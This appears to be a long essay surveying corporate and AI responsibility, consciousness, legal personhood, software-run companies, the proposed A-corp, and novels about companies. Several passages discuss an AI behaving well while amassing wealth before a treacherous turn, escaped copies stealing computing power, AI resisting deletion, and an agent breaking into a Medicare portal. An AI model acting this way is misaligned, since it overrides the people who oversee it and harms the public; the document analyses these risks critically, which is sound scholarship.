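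Da Silva's other objection is to the analogy itself. A company consists of its members, and some of them have accepted legal responsibility for it. An AI system that keeps changing after its developer has sold it has no such members. A developer could accept liability as a condition of getting a licence, but Da Silva thinks the most plausible version of this makes a company answer for its products, which is ordinary corporate responsibility. The Medicare case supports him, since nobody needed a new theory to see that OpenAI should appear at the hearing. List's requirement would help more in cases like the home network in *How to Count AIs*, where no one admitted to running one of the agents, because somebody would have had to accept liability before that agent started work.

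A referee of List's paper suggested that whoever deploys an AI agent could be held liable for its careless conduct, as employers are for that of their employees. Courts judge an employee's carelessness by what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the employee was thinking, and they could apply the same standard to an AI agent. This approach requires neither moral machines nor new agreements.

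### Does it matter where the values came from?

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that robots could not be morally responsible even if they had all the abilities that List requires. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that an agent's history affects its autonomy. Mele imagines Ann, a hard-working philosopher, and Beth, an easy-going colleague. Their dean has Beth brainwashed overnight, and she wakes up with Ann's values. Beth now thinks and works just as Ann does, but Mele denies that she is autonomous in the same way, because somebody else installed her values without giving her a chance to consider them. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is like Beth, since engineers gave it all its values. They reject the responsibility of collective agents for a similar reason, because people also give a company its purposes.

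An obvious reply to this argument is that nobody chooses their upbringing. Parents and schools shape a child's values, and List observes that we do not normally hold parents responsible for what their adult children do. Mele's account allows for this, because children can gradually examine what they have learned and reject some of it. A company can do something similar when its board amends a policy the founders left. A language model can criticise its training in conversation, but its developer decides whether the model changes. The argument is therefore more persuasive against present AI systems than against companies.

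### Could a company be conscious?

None of List's conditions for responsibility involves feelings. An entity is phenomenally conscious if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that entity, as there is for a bat but presumably not for a brick. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, argues that companies are not phenomenally conscious.

He draws on integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, which holds that consciousness depends on how much information a system contains as a whole beyond what its parts contain separately. The theory's current measure is complicated, but a simple one gives the idea. Take two lamps, each equally likely to be on or off. If each lamp repeats its own state from the minute before, then seeing both lamps now tells you both earlier states, which is two bits of information. But each lamp separately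 tells you one bit about its own past, so the whole adds

2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits

Now suppose each lamp copies the other one. Both lamps together still reveal both earlier states, but neither lamp says anything about its own past, so the whole adds

2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits

The mammalian cortex has an enormous amount of this mutual influence. Emails and meetings among a company's staff produce very little by comparison. List concludes that existing companies lack the kind of integration that consciousness requires. The theory also holds that when systems overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious. Each employee's brain is far more integrated than the company, so on this theory only the employees are conscious.

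*What it might be like to be a group agent* calls List's rejection "too quick", arguing that groups could in principle achieve the necessary integration, though their consciousness would be very different from ours. The theory is also in dispute. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that it implies that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a human, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. List's conclusion is widely shared, but this argument for it is not very strong.

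The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialists think that everything is physical, and that we are conscious because of how our physical parts work together. Schwitzgebel argues that they should then accept that some strange beings are conscious. He imagines a squid-like alien whose limbs can detach and still think together by exchanging signals, and another that has millions of ants in its head instead of neurons. If these creatures talk and behave intelligently, he argues, it would be prejudiced to deny that they are conscious because their parts are spread out or alive. The United States also has parts that exchange huge amounts of information, and it keeps track of its surroundings, reports on its own condition and defends itself. Schwitzgebel cannot find a good materialist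 reason to count the aliens as conscious but not the country. He doesn't insist that the country is conscious, and thinks the argument may show how little we should trust common sense or any general theory on this subject.

François Kammerer replied that a materialist can exclude the country because of how it produces its intelligent behaviour. American citizens know that the United States exists and act with it in mind, whereas the ants know nothing about the alien. Like the rule that only the most integrated system is conscious, this reply counts against companies because they have conscious members. It gives no reason to deny consciousness to an AI system, which has no conscious members. The integration argument does count against today's AI, because ordinary computer chips have little of the required feedback, whatever program they run. But List accepts that computers built more like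 brains might have that feedback.

### What people ascribe to companies and machines

In *Intuitions about Consciousness*, which they circulated in 2006, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate how natural sentences about a company called Acme sounded on a seven-point scale. Participants found it natural to say that Acme intended or wanted something, but strange to say that it was experiencing great joy. They also preferred sentences in which Acme was upset to ones in which it was "feeling" upset. Critics noticed that the sentences without "feeling" also mentioned what Acme was upset about, which might explain some of the difference. In a 2010 study, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found people in Hong Kong more willing than Americans to attribute feelings to groups.

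The reluctance affects how people treat companies. In *Corporations are Cyborgs* (2015), Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier found that people readily become angry at a company that does wrong but feel little sympathy for one that is wronged. They attribute this to people's belief that companies can think but not feel. An earlier survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner suggests that people see machines in a similar way. More than 2,000 people compared the minds of humans, animals, God and a robot, and rated the robot as moderately able to plan and act but almost unable to feel. Across all the characters, they associated the capacity to act with deserving punishment and the capacity to feel with deserving protection.

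Language models may be changing this. When Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT for a 2024 study, 67% saw at least some possibility that it has experiences, and people who used it more attributed more experience to it. Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) found in surveys of over 3,000 people that many wanted to punish an AI that caused harm, although they did not think it had a mental state that would justify punishment or that punishing it would do any good. They also did not want AI systems to own assets, but an AI without assets could not pay a fine. These results can help predict whom the public will blame after an accident, but they don't establish who deserves the blame.

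### Rights without feelings

A university can own buildings, employ lecturers and sue a builder for unfinished work. It has these rights because they help it teach and do research, which benefits people. List calls such rights derivative, and contrasts them with the non-derivative rights of a being that matters for its own sake. A company can have many responsibilities but only derivative rights, while a newborn baby has non-derivative rights and no responsibilities. If a legislature decides that people would be better off without a certain type of company, it owes nothing to the companies themselves, though it may owe something to their owners and staff.

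List would apply the same test to AI systems that are not conscious. Whether the law should let such a system own property or make contracts would depend entirely on whether this helps people and other beings that matter in themselves. He thinks consciousness, or at least the potential for it, is necessary for non-derivative rights, though it may not be sufficient.

If an AI system were conscious and had such rights, its usefulness alone would no longer determine how it should be treated. Deleting it might wrong the system itself, whereas dissolving a bakery does not wrong the bakery. Punishment could also hurt the system, while a fine on a company hurts only people. Starting a thousand copies for an afternoon might create a thousand beings, each with its own claims. It would be hard to tell whether a system was conscious, because a model trained on human writing can describe pain whether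 or not it feels any. The developer would be best placed to investigate, but it would have a financial interest in the answer, since a finding that the system had rights would limit its freedom to copy and delete the software.

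## Legal personhood and companies run by software

A legislature could make an AI system a legal person, as a university is, without deciding whether the system feels anything. A legal person is anything, human or not, that the law allows to hold rights and duties. Legal persons do not all have the same rights, and a company cannot vote or marry. The Whanganui River in New Zealand has been a legal person since 2017, and two human guardians act for it. Few lawyers doubt that a state could give software a similar status, but lawyers disagree about whether it should and whether company law already lets private individuals do so themselves.

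### Three theories of the company

Lawyers have long argued about what kind of thing a company is. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) sorts their answers into three theories, which have very different implications for AI.

One theory is that a company is created by the state. In the *Dartmouth College* case of 1819, the US Supreme Court called a corporation an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". On this view, a company is a person because an official entered it in a register, and an AI system could become a person in the same way. Its intelligence would not matter. A legislature could make even a thermostat a legal person if it decided that this was useful.

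Another theory is that a company is a group of people who agree to act as one for convenience. "The bakery owns the ovens" is then shorthand for a set of agreements among its ten founders. American judges have reasoned this way when extending rights to companies. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court allowed a family-owned chain of craft shops to refuse, on religious grounds, to cover certain contraceptives in its employees' health insurance. The Court reasoned that protecting the company's religious freedom protected its owners. An AI system has no members, so this argument does not support giving it rights.

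The remaining theory is that a company is a real entity with interests of its own, which the law merely acknowledges. French and List hold versions of this view. If a company qualifies for legal personhood by being an agent, a sufficiently capable AI system might qualify too. But Chesterman observes that theorists and sociologists like this theory more than legislators and judges do, and that even a real entity becomes a legal person only when the state recognizes it as one.

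Judges rarely choose between the three theories. The philosopher John Dewey pointed out in 1926 that courts had managed well without an agreed theory of legal persons, and that theory had sometimes hindered them. Writers on AI have mostly followed his advice to concentrate on consequences.

### From trustee to "electronic person"

The legal scholar Lawrence Solum opened the modern debate in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) by asking whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who looks after property for another person's benefit. He imagined a program that at first only advises a human trustee on investments. Later it makes every decision while the human signs the papers, and eventually people wonder why they still pay the human. Solum thought insurance could address the objection that a program could not compensate anyone if it broke its duties. He took more seriously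 the worry that it would lack the judgment to handle events the trust's founder had not foreseen.

Solum also asked whether an AI could ever deserve constitutional rights. He thought that if a machine behaved like a person in every respect, and scientists' findings about its workings supported that impression, people would find it hard to keep insisting that it lacked something essential, such as a soul. He offered all this as a thought experiment, since no program of the time came close.

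In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. The resolution, which passed by 396 votes to 123, also proposed a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic persons the following year, and the Commission never proposed them. In 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

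The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against making AI systems legal persons in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They feared that companies would use electronic persons to avoid liability. Suppose a driverless delivery van is a legal person and runs over a cyclist. The manufacturer can blame the van, leaving the cyclist to sue a van that owns nothing. Their precedents include the International Tin Council, a separate legal person that governments had set up to keep the price of tin steady. When it ran out of money in 1985, it owed banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds, and the English courts would not let these creditors recover the debts from the member governments.

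Air Canada tried something like this defence in a small case about its chatbot, which had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, and a tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That argument would be much more plausible if chatbots were legal persons, but in 2024 the tribunal called it "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

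Chesterman agrees with Bryson and her co-authors, and adds reasons why companies are a poor precedent. People can ultimately trace a company's decisions to human managers and shareholders, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. Limited liability already tempts people to hide behind companies, which is why courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay. Software also does not need to be a person to do business. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, two programs can conclude a binding contract for their users without any human reviewing it. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and, for now, none should. He prefers traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security against accidents.

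His contrast between companies and AI is less sharp than it looks. After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, investigators could question everyone involved but found nobody whose fault matched the deaths. A legislature could also answer the objection that an electronic person would have no money to pay damages by refusing to register one without insurance, as the European Parliament had more or less proposed. If the manufacturer paid the premiums, it would still have a reason to build safer vans. But that scheme works just as well without making the van a person, so the objectors only have to show that electronic persons would be unnecessary, not that they would be disastrous.

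Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and a Utah law of 2024 forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. All three laws also exclude animals and features of the natural environment. A more detailed bill, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would stop AI systems from owning property, managing companies or marrying. The three enacted laws deny personhood to the AI itself, but a company is a legal person whoever or whatever makes its decisions, so these laws do not obviously stop anyone from putting software in charge of one.

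### Persons the law makes and persons it finds

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) argues that much of this debate confuses two kinds of legal person. Fictional persons, such as companies, exist because the law creates them, and the law can limit their rights or dissolve them. Non-fictional persons, whom lawyers usually call natural persons, exist whether or not the law recognizes them, as a baby exists before it has a birth certificate. "Natural" here means "not created by convention" rather than "not manufactured", so a machine could in principle be a natural person.

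A company cannot become a natural person by gaining rights one at a time, because its rights have a different source from a natural person's. Under this scheme, even a river with legal personality is a fictional person. Strictly speaking, that person is an arrangement of human guardians with duties towards the river, since a legislature can abolish the arrangement but not the river.

Lawmakers could treat a future AI system as an object, attach a fictional person to it, or recognise it as a natural person. Alexander and colleagues choose between these options by asking which would keep the law coherent, meaning free of contradictions and arbitrary exceptions. They recommend treating the systems of 2025 as objects, although doing so already strains the law on accidents and copyright. They tentatively favour natural personhood for much more humanlike systems. People may want to marry a companion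 robot, leave it money or set it free, and the law allows none of these with an object. Alexander and colleagues think a corporate form would solve some of these problems but create others.

Coherence seems too weak to support this conclusion. A law that treated robots as property and barred them from marrying or inheriting would not contradict itself. It would seem arbitrary only to those who already believed that robots were people. Alexander and colleagues cite slavery as a warning, because the law treated enslaved people as property in some respects and as persons in others. But that law was intolerable because they were people, and it would still have been intolerable if it had been consistent. Legislators deciding whether to recognise an AI system as a natural person still have to find out what the system is like.

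Granting legal personhood to an AI would also require deciding which part of the system to recognise. Deshpande, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphization of AI*, report that ChatGPT's behaviour changed considerably depending on the character it was told to play, and ask whether personhood should belong to the character, the model or the firm. Company law offers a way round this, because a company's registered identity does not depend on what runs it.

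### How to leave a company to a program

In 2014 and 2015 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how somebody could use an American limited liability company (LLC) to give software most of the powers of a legal person without any new law. An LLC has members instead of shareholders, and they can arrange almost everything about it in a contract called the operating agreement. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but an LLC does not need directors.

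The route has four steps.

1. A woman registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a certain program decides. If the program orders flour, the company buys flour.
3. She transfers the program to the company, along with some money and computers.
4. She resigns, and nobody takes her place.

If this works, the company owns the program that directs it, and no human has the power to overrule the program. The program is still not a legal person, but through the company it can sign contracts, hold a bank account and go to court.

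The obvious legal obstacle is that, under the model act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 days in a row without members. Bayern reads this rule as a default that applies only if the operating agreement doesn't set a different one. The act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. The woman can therefore write into the agreement that the company will continue without members.

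But an operating agreement is an agreement among members, so it is odd to say that a company with no members remains bound by one. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, argued in 2018 that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would not let people use a loophole to turn software into a legal person. Legislatures presumably meant the 90 days to give a dead owner's family time to find a new member, and none had debated whether companies should continue after all human involvement ends.

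In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern replied that his critics overestimated how easily anyone can challenge a business structure that satisfies the statute. He argued that company law has always accommodated novelties. A judge who wanted to forbid control by software would also have to decide how much control was too much, since many human managers already do what a computer recommends. Bayern's argument also works for companies that have members. Two LLCs could each be the other's only member, leaving no human in either. Alternatively, a human could remain a member but sign away any power to interfere.

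Bayern's reading of the statutes is clever and may well be right, but a legislature could close the loophole with one sentence requiring every LLC to have a human member who can overrule its software. It would not need to limit how much software a company uses, because it would be regulating who is responsible for the company.

### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, a specialist in business law, accepted that Bayern's route works and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over companies run by people is greatest. A human fraudster fears prison, and the police may turn his accomplices against him. Punishment doesn't deter a program, and somebody can start another copy if the authorities find the first. A registered company would also give the program a respectable name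 under which to rent offices and hire people who didn't know they were working for a program.

LoPucki did not think governments could easily stop this. They mostly do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. States and countries also compete for registration fees, which discourages them from asking awkward questions. Arbel and colleagues note that many American states still let people form an LLC without disclosing who owns it. In 2021 Congress required most small companies to report their real owners to the federal government, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

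LoPucki's own reasoning suggests that the ban he wanted on companies of this kind would achieve little, because officials could not enforce it if they could not tell which companies a program controlled. An AI agent can also break the law without a company, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke into the Medicare portal. A company would mainly help an AI that needed to deal with honest people over a long period.

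### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from LoPucki. To address the problem of counting AI agents, they think governments should create a special type of company for them, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, and eventually require AI agents to use it. AIs run the A-corp, but unlike Bayern's company, it always has human owners, who must disclose their identities.

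An ordinary company acts through identifiable people. If a stranger orders a tonne of flour in a bakery's name, the mill can phone the bakery and ask whether he works there. That check doesn't work for AIs that copy themselves and vanish, so an A-corp acts only through digital certificates. When the owner sets up the A-corp, an AI manager receives a secret cryptographic key. Whatever the manager signs with the key is legally the company's act, and nothing counts as the company's act without a valid signature.

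The manager can also issue tokens that grant limited powers. In the story of the slow home network, Claude could hold the key and give each of its seventeen copies a different token. One token might let a copy view the network settings but not change them, and another might let a copy spend up to $100. A model from a different developer could get a token to read the settings and give advice. Each token can expire on a set date, and the manager can revoke it earlier.

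A public register would hold the information needed to check the signatures. A bank could then verify in a fraction of a second that an agent belonged to a certain A-corp and was authorized to borrow $10,000, much as a web browser checks that it has reached a bank's real website. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the signatures to the key and then to the owner. In an ordinary purchase, the seller would not need to know who the owner was, just as a shop that accepts a credit card need not know much about the customer.

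Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to insist on such certificates, but they do not think voluntary use would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car did not choose to deal with it. Some AIs will lie about their identity, some customers will prefer anonymous suppliers, and others would rather not know. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should require AI agents to present certificates in significant dealings and require businesses to check them. They answer LoPucki's point about lenient jurisdictions by arguing that an AI business needs computing power and access to large markets, and that the United States can impose conditions on both.

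Wyoming and Tennessee already let groups register companies in which an algorithm makes the decisions, usually on a blockchain. The people who use these companies often want to stay anonymous and avoid dealing with governments, whereas an A-corp would exist so that governments could find its owners.

The owners would have limited liability, as shareholders do. Courts could still make them pay if they had given the A-corp far too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered the harm would be liable in any case. Bryson's objection is therefore weaker against an A-corp than against an electronic person with no money, but it still applies.

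### Would the AIs police one another?

Tracing an act to a human owner is the simpler part of Arbel and colleagues' proposal. They also claim that A-corps would make AIs behave better even when no human is watching.

1. Whatever an AI agent is trying to achieve, it needs resources, and above all computing power, without which it cannot run.
2. If the law requires certificates, an AI can hold and use resources only through an A-corp.
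3. When an A-corp causes harm or breaks a contract, a court can take its assets, which leaves its AIs less able to achieve their goals.
4. The AI manager therefore has a strong reason to give wide powers only to AIs that share its goals, and to supervise the rest.
5. Managers will sometimes choose badly, but their A-corps will lose their money and close, so that most of the survivors act like single agents with consistent goals.

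If a junior employee signs a lease without permission, the bakery can often argue that he had no authority. An A-corp could not argue this about an AI with a valid token, because in law the AI would not exist apart from the company. This harsh rule strengthens the fourth step, because a manager that trusted the wrong AI would have nobody to sue.

Suppose one copy of Claude holds the key and has been told to book a flight to Istanbul, while another has been told to book one to Copenhagen and asks to help. The Istanbul copy cannot be sure whether the other will cooperate or secretly book its own flight. It might first let the other copy look up the price of a car to the airport, then let it book the car, and trust it with more as it gained confidence. It could even employ an AI with quite different goals by letting it use a little of the company's computing power as it liked. Founders of ordinary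 companies treat partners and staff similarly.

This is plausible, but the manager has a reason to police only what might cost the A-corp money. Suppose an A-corp has assets of £50,000. Each year there is a 10% chance that one of its AIs will drain the account, and a 1% chance that another will cause an accident that costs strangers £1 million. A separate check, costing £2,000 a year, would remove each danger.

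| Danger | Average yearly harm | Average yearly loss to the A-corp | Does the check pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI drains the account | £5,000 | £5,000 | Yes |
| An accident harms strangers | £10,000 | £500 | No |

On average, the accident does more harm than the check costs, but the A-corp can lose only the £50,000 it has. Its average loss is 1% of that, or £500, which is far less than the cost of the check. The A-corp would need at least £200,000 for the check to pay for itself. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Steven Shavell described in the 1980s. A law could reduce it by requiring insurance or a minimum amount of capital, and an insurer that had to cover the full £1 million would probably insist on the check.

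Another weakness is that the assets belong to the human owners. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that owners who disliked the AI's spending could pay themselves everything as dividends and close the company. They suggest that sensible owners would let a productive AI keep some resources, as a kind of salary. But an AI will protect the company's money for the sake of its own goals only if those goals are lasting and it expects to keep using the money. For example, a copy of a model whose only task is to book one flight has no use for next year's computing power.

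Shared goals do not guarantee good behaviour towards outsiders either. If every AI in an A-corp is trying to defraud pensioners, the manager will supervise them carefully to make the fraud succeed. The A-corp's internal discipline protects the public only to the extent that the A-corp risks being caught, which depends on how good the police are.

There is no direct evidence, since nobody has yet run a population of A-corps. In the AI organisations that Anthropic tested, agents who reviewed one another's work often let mistakes through, but those agents had no assets to lose. In an online simulation by Arbel and colleagues, language models change their behaviour as the expected legal penalties change. This suggests that models take account of a penalty described to them, which is not enough to support the theory. A better test would give teams of agents a shared budget over several months,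 fine some of them for harm to outsiders, and see whether those teams supervised their members more closely than teams that risked no fine.

### Feelings, betrayal and wealth

Arbel and colleagues answer three objections to the A-corp. The simplest is that they treat software as if it were human, when punishment works on people by frightening and hurting them. They reply that only behaviour matters. In their view, an AI that reliably pursues a goal will avoid losing the resources it needs, whether or not it fears anything. This answers the objection about feelings, but a sceptic can still doubt that AIs will pursue goals so reliably, given how easily a profit mandate swayed some models.

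More worryingly, an AI might behave well for years while it grew rich, then turn on people once it was strong enough. AI researchers call this a treacherous turn, and an A-corp might supply the money for it. Arbel and colleagues answer that an ambitious AI would seek resources anyway, and that it had better do so where courts can see and seize them. An AI with a lawful way to pursue its goals also has less to gain from rebellion. If thousands of other A-corps profit from trade and stable laws, they have a reason to help stop one that attacks the system.

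The first of these answers, seizure, deters an AI only while the authorities are stronger than it is, and a treacherous AI would by definition wait until they no longer were. The hope that other A-corps would help is more substantial, but it depends on them not colluding with the rebel.

The remaining objection is that successful A-corps could leave AIs in control of most of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to the few companies that develop the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who had lost their jobs, or to everybody. Such taxes might do less damage than taxes on human work, because people may work less if they keep less of their pay, while an AI may have no interest in leisure. Voters could also keep AIs out of critical industries, or allow an A-corp to grow only if it had a good record.

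All of these remedies assume that voters and governments keep enough power to use them, which *Gradual Disempowerment* questions. But the objection also applies to ordinary companies, not just A-corps. If ordinary companies replace their staff with software, they could produce the same concentration of wealth, and officials might find it harder to see.

### Dissolving a company and switching off a person

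The state could close an A-corp that became dangerous. Alexander and Simon return to the difference between fictional and natural persons in a 2026 paper, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They argue that a state may dissolve the companies it creates, so corporate personhood for AI raises no special problem about shutting it down.

In practice, dissolving a corporation is harder than this suggests. In the *Dartmouth College* case, the Supreme Court gave the classic description of a corporation as a creature of law, but it also stopped New Hampshire from rewriting the college's charter because the charter was a contract. States responded by reserving the power to amend or repeal the charters they granted, but they still normally have to persuade a court to dissolve a corporation. In 2022, a judge refused to let New York's attorney general seek the dissolution of the National Rifle Association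 over its leaders' misuse of funds, because he considered the penalty too drastic.

Dissolving a company also does not stop the people or software that ran it. If a court closes the bakery, the bakers may open another one. The software that managed an A-corp may likewise still be running on somebody's computers after the A-corp is closed, and the only sure way to stop it is to switch off those computers. Arbel and colleagues would reply that an AI without an A-corp could not lawfully buy computing power, and they compare an escaped copy of a model with no resources to DNA in a test tube. This restriction would hamper an AI that had to buy computing power, but not one that stole it or had a human accomplice.

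Shutting down an AI that the law regarded as a natural person would interfere with its rights. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, have all warned that giving AI systems rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon take the warning seriously but think it conflates deletion with suspension. Deleting an AI person would destroy it, while suspending it and keeping a complete copy of its model and current state would allow it to resume later. They suppose that such an AI would have a right to continued existence, like the human right to life, and argue that only deletion would violate it. Suspension would restrict the AI's liberty, which the law already allows for humans in prison, quarantine or compulsory psychiatric care.

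American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure a person is owed. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest. For an AI suspected of being dangerous, the test would favour quick suspension, because suspension can be reversed and the danger may be enormous. Alexander and Simon imagine a trusted monitoring system, not itself a person, that could suspend an AI immediately on detecting certain warning signs. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. Since the suspended AI would be unconscious, a representative it had chosen beforehand would speak for it. The government would have to justify the suspension again at regular intervals and check whether new methods could make the AI safe.

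They also think such rights could make AIs easier to control. An AI that expects to be deleted has a strong reason to resist, but it would lose much less by cooperating if it had a credible guarantee that it would be turned back on. This works only if the AI believes the guarantee and can predict what humans will do years later.

Alexander and Simon go too far when they say that a suspended AI loses no future opportunities. An AI that wakes after ten years may find that somebody else has finished its work and that the people it knew have died. Alexander and Simon accept that a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion, but it is hard to tell when a long suspension has become endless, particularly if nobody finds a way to make the system safe. They also admit that locking up an AI for what it might do, based on a calculated probability, would be the most controversial part of their scheme.

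Deletion would be much harder to justify. A court that must choose the least restrictive means cannot approve deletion if suspension is enough to protect the public. A court could then order deletion only as a punishment after a trial, and Alexander and Simon would hold it to the same standards as the death penalty, which many countries have abolished. If an AI person of this kind managed an A-corp, a court could dissolve the company like any other, but it would have to treat the AI much as it treats a human director whose company has closed.

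## Fiction in which companies behave like machines

Novelists were writing about companies that no human controls long before Bayern asked whether American law allows them, and cartoonists had the idea even earlier. In April 1874, New York's *Daily Graphic* printed Frank Bellew's "The American Frankenstein", with the railway as the monster, according to the National Humanities Center's *The Octopus in the West*. A novelist has a harder job than a cartoonist, because a plot has to show how a company does things when it can act only through people.

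### The railway in *The Octopus*

Frank Norris's *The Octopus* (1901) is about Californian wheat farmers and the Pacific and Southwestern Railroad, which Norris modelled on the real Southern Pacific. Early in the book, a locomotive runs into a flock of sheep at night. A poet called Presley hears the animals dying and comes to see the engine as a symbol of the company, a "soulless Force" that is as indifferent as a machine to the destruction it leaves behind.

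The railway is mechanical in a different way when it applies its freight rules to the farmers. Magnus Derrick has ordered ploughs from the East, and they reach his local station just before the rains, but he can't have them. Under the railway's regulations, they must first go to San Francisco at 40 cents a ton, and he must then pay another 51 cents a ton to bring them back. The railway's agent, S. Behrman, politely offers to hurry the ploughs along, but says "I can't change the freight regulation of the road". He sounds like one of Wiener's literal-minded machines, but the regulation is not a mistake, because it earns the railway a second freight charge.

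The railway later asks $27 an acre for Derrick's land, though the farmers say it had promised to sell at $2.50. The dispute ends in a gunfight that kills eight men. Presley goes to confront the company's president, Shelgrim, expecting an ogre, but sees him refuse to sack a bookkeeper who drinks and nearly double the man's pay. Shelgrim then tells him that railways build themselves in response to supply and demand. Presley has no answer when Shelgrim says that he could bankrupt the company but can't control it, and that Presley should "blame conditions, not men".

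If the railway's president can double a bookkeeper's pay on a whim, he can presumably change a freight rule. Strong competition might have prevented that, but the farmers have no other railway to use, and they accuse this one of buying the officials who regulate its rates.

The historian Richard White, in *Richard White on Frank Norris, The Octopus, and the Southern Pacific Railroad*, thinks that Norris accurately described how rates were set and that real agents did what Behrman does, but much less well. In the Southern Pacific's archives White found divided, quarrelsome and often inept managers, whom he compares to "fat men in an Octopus suit". Norris gives those failings to the farmers. Their League has 600 members who have promised to fight, but only eleven men turn up, and their leader has secretly paid bribes. In the novel, the farmers have a severe principal-agent problem and the railway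 has almost none, which makes the farmers' defeat look inevitable. Yet the real company, despite its managers' failings, also won the real dispute, which led to a gunfight at Mussel Slough in 1880, so a company can evidently ruin people without being much like a machine.

*Corporate Personhood(s)* (McCarthy, 2016), a study of American law and novels of the period, traces the railway's power to incorporation, which gave it perpetual life and limited liability. McCarthy describes the corporate person as a prosthesis for the people behind it. On this view, Shelgrim's speech is an excuse, because a prosthesis does what its wearer wants. A note attached to an 1886 Supreme Court case about the real Southern Pacific's taxes recorded the judges' opinion that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection covered corporations, and later courts treated the matter as settled.

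### The bank in *The Grapes of Wrath*

In John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), landowners and their agents tell tenant farmers in Oklahoma to leave. Several of the visitors blame the bank, which they say breathes profits as people breathe air and dies if it stops growing. The tenants object that a bank is only made of men. The visitors reply that a bank can do what every man in it hates, and that "men made it, but they can't control it." Charles Stross also compared profits to the air people breathe in 2017.

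The tenants and their visitors disagree about the same question as List and Spiegel. The tenants think "the bank" is shorthand for some people, while the visitors think it is something more. But the visitors have a motive for thinking so. Steinbeck observes that those who call the bank a monster take no responsibility for it, and that some of them worship its mathematics because it saves them from thinking and feeling. What they say is therefore poor evidence that nobody could stop the evictions.

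Steinbeck's bank most resembles a machine in how easily its workers can be replaced. A neighbour's son, earning three dollars a day, comes to knock down a tenant's house with a tractor. When the tenant threatens to shoot him, he answers that another driver would soon arrive. He takes orders from the bank, and he has heard that the bank was ordered by the East to make the land profitable or be closed. The tenant asks who he can shoot, and the driver says there may be nobody.

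McCarthy describes a modern case with the same difficulty. General Motors concealed a faulty ignition switch that was linked to 124 deaths. It paid $900 million to settle criminal charges over the switch, but prosecutors charged none of its staff over the deaths.

In *The Grapes of Wrath*, one tractor does the work of twelve or fourteen families, so the owners no longer need the tenants and can ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will put nearly everybody in the tenants' position. A chain of people carries out the novel's evictions, each believing they have no choice, and the story would be weaker if any of them had one. In reality there was some choice. In 1933 Minnesota passed a law that let courts postpone foreclosures on farms and homes, and the Supreme Court upheld it the following year. Steinbeck allows for this, since his tenant decides that men made this bad thing and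 can change it.

Steinbeck thought that a group could have a life of its own without being a monster. San José State University's *The Grapes of Wrath* connects the novel with his phalanx theory, in which individuals form a more organised whole. The migrants who help one another on the road to California become such a whole, and they are the most hopeful thing in the book.

### Companies and an AI in *Neuromancer*

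William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) features both powerful companies and an AI. Case, a hacker, lives in a world run by "zaibatsus", a Japanese word for family-controlled conglomerates that Gibson applies to all multinationals. Case reflects that nobody could kill a zaibatsu by assassinating a dozen executives, since others would move up and take over its stored memory. He thinks of each zaibatsu as a single organism, like the wasps' nest he once tried to burn. *Corporate Identity*, a short essay on the novel, connects this passage with the growing corporate power that Gibson saw around him.

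Norris and Steinbeck had also described companies that could replace their staff. In his novel, Gibson explains how such a company might keep its knowledge by storing it in machines. Real companies are more fragile, since they lose much of their knowledge when staff leave, and few large ones stay independent for long.

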